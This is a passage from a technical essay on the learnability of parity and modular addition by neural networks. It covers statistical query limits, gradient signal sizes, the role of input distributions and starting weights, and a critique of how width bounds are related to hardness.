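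Elimination needs k independent equations. Random examples sometimes repeat what earlier ones imply, so the learner may need a few more than k. For bits, it needs 1.6 more on average when k is large. For p = 47, exactly k examples are enough in 98% of cases (own calculation). With 16 operands modulo 257, elimination usually needs 16 examples, while the networks of Saxena and colleagues trained on millions. This comparison favors elimination because the method assumes from the start that the rule is a weighted sum.

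Noise ruins the method because elimination combines many equations, and their errors combine too. If 10% of the labels for a parity are wrong, the sum of 20 labels is correct only 50.6% of the time (own calculation). Noisy examples can still contain enough information to identify the parity. When each label is correct with probability ½ + ε, Barak and colleagues put the number of examples needed at about k · log d / ε². Finding the parity from those examples is harder. The algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, mentioned in *From Approximation to Emergence*, takes more than polynomial time but less than exponential. For sparse parities, researchers believe that even a very low noise level makes the number of steps at least a power of d whose exponent grows with k. Several cryptographic schemes depend on this.

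### What gradient descent does with sparse parity

Neural networks can learn sparse parities with an amount of computation close to the SQ limit. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of networks on inputs of d = 10, 20 or 30 random bits, of which k = 2, 3 or 4 mattered. The networks included ReLU and power networks of various widths and single sinusoidal neurons. For some learning rate, every kind solved every case within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of d, with an exponent proportional to k. On larger inputs, the growth became steeper.

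In most of these runs, the error stayed at chance for a long time and then fell abruptly. Two results suggest that the networks were not finding the right bits by random search, although the error curves resemble it. No run succeeded early, as some would in a random search, and repeating a run with the same starting weights and different data gave similar training times.

Barak and colleagues trace the progress to the gradient. Take one ReLU neuron whose weights are all 1. The gradient for bit i is, up to its sign, the average of y · xᵢ over the inputs that activate the neuron. If bit i is relevant, xᵢ cancels its own factor in y and leaves a product of k−1 bits. If not, it adds a factor and makes a product of k+1 bits. The neuron is active when most bits are +1, and this majority is more strongly correlated with products of few bits than with products of slightly more. The relevant bits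 therefore have larger gradients, and training slowly amplifies the difference. With 51 bits, the sizes are (own calculation):

| Relevant bits | Gradient for relevant bits | Gradient for other bits | Examples for signal to match sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 160 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 380,000 |
| 6 | 0.00007 | 0.000008 | 93 million |

So the gradient does point at the right bits, but the signal soon becomes too faint to measure. Barak and colleagues use this gradient signal to prove that ReLU networks with starting weights of ±1 converge. For large enough d, the batch size grows like dᵏ, but the required width is exponential only in k and doesn't increase with d. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), which builds on this work, also highlights that the width doesn't depend on d. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and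 colleagues, 2024) cites a later result that needs only about dᵏ⁻¹ examples, which matches the SQ limit.

In the experiments, training times levelled off as the networks got wider. If the networks had been searching at random, then with a thousand times as many neurons, they should have found the relevant bits far sooner. The networks also learned from noisy labels, sometimes reaching 100% accuracy, so they can hardly have been doing Gaussian elimination.

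### When the data give the rule away

The SQ argument assumes uniformly random inputs. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, change the inputs and get a very different result. Half of their examples are uniform. In each example of the other half, the k relevant bits are all +1 or all −1, and the remaining bits are random. For odd k, the label of such an example equals the value its relevant bits share. Over the whole dataset, each relevant bit then has a correlation of ½ with the label, and each irrelevant bit has a correlation of zero.

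One gradient step is enough to separate the relevant bits from the rest. Daniely and Malach prove that a network with one hidden layer and a number of neurons polynomial in k can then learn the parity if d is large compared with k. They also prove that a linear classifier on fixed features fails on the same data unless it has exponentially many features or exponentially large weights. The training lists with many zeros, described earlier, work similarly because they also make small groups of operands informative about the answer.

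Intermediate values also provide a signal. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) arranges the relevant bits of a hidden parity in a tree, where each node is the product of the two nodes below it and the root is the label. Without the intermediate values, a learner given a polynomial number of approximate gradients still has almost the same error as a useless predictor. With them, each step is a parity of only two values. For 8 relevant bits out of 100, there are 186 billion possible subsets, but a learner that sees all seven products only has to find seven pairs, with at most 5,565 candidates for each (own calculation).

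This also bears on the tree of squaring modules, which can add many operands with few neurons. Barak and colleagues consider a network with two layers of squaring neurons learning the parity of four bits. If the first layer trains on its own to predict the label, its gradient is exactly zero, because squaring a weighted sum of bits gives products of at most two bits, and no such product is correlated with the parity of four. When both layers train together, the gradient passed back through the second layer can train the first to compute the pairs, and this worked in preliminary experiments.

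### One fixed parity

None of this explains why a network should struggle with the parity of all its input bits. There is only one such function, so a learner can output it without making any queries. But Shoshani and Shamir point out that, in practice, standard networks fail to learn the full parity once the number of bits is even moderately large.

They prove that this must happen for one common kind of training. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and starts from Gaussian random weights. Training follows the exact gradient of the correlation between output and label, with a little Gaussian noise added at each step. For any fixed parity of k bits, including the parity of all the input bits, the correlation stays below e^(−k/18) unless the width or the number of steps is exponentially large.

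The reason is again a tiny gradient. A ReLU neuron divides the inputs into those that activate it and those that don't, and its gradient depends on how this division correlates with the parity. For Gaussian weights and k bits, the average squared correlation is below 6e^(−k/4). For 100 bits, the typical correlation is therefore below 0.00001, and the added noise moves the weights more than the gradient does. But the theorem's constants are loose. For 100 neurons, 1,000 steps and noise of variance 1, it applies only from about 1,500 bits (own calculation), while real networks fail with far fewer.

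Abbe and colleagues show how much this depends on the starting weights. If each weight starts at +1 or −1 instead, a ReLU network can learn the full parity of d bits perfectly in polynomial time. With suitable biases, it needs only order d⁴ neurons and a single gradient step on the output weights. A weight of −1 flips the sign of its input, and flipping inputs changes the full parity by at most a sign. For learning parity, each neuron is therefore equivalent, up to a sign, to one with all weights equal to 1, whose output depends on the number of positive bits.

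The majority function of 51 bits has a correlation of 0.11 with the parity of all 51, exactly as large as with a single bit, but only about 5 × 10⁻⁹ with the parity of 25 bits (own calculation). Starting weights of ±1 thus help with the full parity but not with a parity of half the bits. Abbe and colleagues prove that this advantage survives random changes of order 1/d to the weights, but that the gradient becomes exponentially small with large enough changes of constant size. They leave the range in between open.

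Parity can be hard to learn by gradient descent even when the loss has no bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies the full parity in a tree-shaped model that multiplies small tables of numbers. The model has no bad local minima among its minimum-norm solutions. Downhill paths lead out of one half-learned state, but each has an order of at least half the number of bits. A higher order means a flatter start, so a gradient method would get very little signal to follow these paths.

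### The plain sum for larger moduli

For an odd prime p, the plain sum is closer to a hidden rule than the full parity is (own calculation). With one-hot encoding, multiplying an operand by a non-zero coefficient only renames its symbols, which is equivalent to shuffling that operand's weights. If every operand has a separate embedding and all weights start out random and independent, the network does equally well on average on all (p−1)ᵏ rules with non-zero coefficients, so a₁ + a₂ + a₃ is no easier to learn than 5a₁ + 2a₂ + 9a₃.

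The SQ argument therefore applies to the plain sum too, for this kind of learner. The differences that a query can detect have squares that add up to at most p−1, and they are spread over (p−1)ᵏ equally likely rules. The typical signal in a query that depends only on the network's random weights is then at most

(p−1)^(−(k−1)/2)

For p = 47, this is 0.15 with two operands, 0.003 with four and 0.00007 with six. Making the sampling noise equally small takes 46, about 97,000 and about 206 million examples, respectively. Half of all possible inputs is far more than that in each case, which may be why the experiments with half the inputs succeeded. The argument proves nothing for p = 2, where 1 is the only non-zero coefficient, so the full parity needed separate proofs.

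This simple count doesn't apply to networks with a shared embedding, because a shared embedding allows only the same renaming for every operand. It also doesn't apply to networks that receive the numbers as points on a circle.

### Does exponential width reflect the hardness of parity?

Li and colleagues write that their theorem requires a number of neurons exponential in k to represent the maximum-margin solution. Their claim that this aligns well with the known hardness of sparse parity doesn't hold as stated.

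The theorem for modular addition shows only that its width is sufficient, and it assumes p > 2, so it doesn't cover parity. Setting p = 2 in its width formula, 2^(2k−2) · (p−1), would give 262,144 neurons for ten bits. Morwani and colleagues also have a margin theorem for sparse parity, with k-th powers as the activation, which requires only 2ᵏ⁻¹ neurons, or 512 for ten bits. In their maximum-margin networks, the weights on all relevant bits have the same size, and their signs have to fit the sign of the output. Irrelevant bits have zero weights, because nonzero weights would use up part of the norm without adding to the margin.

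Li and colleagues also credit Daniely and Malach with showing that networks with one hidden layer need exponentially many neurons or training steps to learn sparse parity, but neither of the two main theorems in that work shows this. The exponential lower bound applies to linear classifiers on fixed features, while neural networks are shown to succeed with polynomially many neurons on the special inputs.

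The width needed to represent parity doesn't determine how hard parity is for an SQ learner. The SQ bound limits the number and precision of the queries, regardless of the network's size. A single cosine neuron can represent any parity, but finding its weights from uniform data is as hard for an SQ learner as finding the weights of a million neurons. Daniely and Malach make learning easy by changing the input distribution, without changing the function or the width needed to represent it.

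The link to parity still partly holds, because a maximum-margin network with k-th powers needs exponential width to compute parity (own calculation). Its neurons have weights of equal size on the relevant bits, so they differ only in their sign patterns, and opposite patterns are equivalent. All inputs must also have the same margin, and a Fourier expansion over the sign patterns shows that this happens only if all 2ᵏ⁻¹ distinct patterns contribute equally. The ten-neuron network in the first table computes parity exactly, but its margin is smaller relative to its norm. Training that favours large margins would therefore push a power network towards exponential width, at least for parity.

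The two difficulties also have a common source in the product term, which Marchetti and colleagues prove is the only part of a neuron's output that is correlated with the answer when training starts. Isolating it from the cross-terms costs power networks their width. Gradient descent has to detect it among the same cross-terms, and it becomes harder to see as k grows. For a neuron with a k-th power and random weights of ±1, the correlation between its output and the full parity is (own calculation):

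| Operands | Correlation with the parity | Examples for signal to match sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 14 |
| 6 | 0.085 | 140 |
| 8 | 0.026 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 0.0078 | 17,000 |

The signal shrinks by about a factor of three for every two additional operands, even with the right activation, no irrelevant bits and starting weights that suit the full parity.

But the width and the amount of data needed don't grow at the same rate, even though they have a common source. In the convergence proof of Barak and colleagues, the width depends exponentially on k alone, while the batch size grows like dᵏ. With four relevant bits, going from 50 to 100 total bits leaves the width almost unchanged but multiplies the batch size by about 16. The width doesn't have to be exponential for other activations. Huang and Li use only two sine neurons, but switching to sine doesn't change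 the SQ bound for hidden coefficients.
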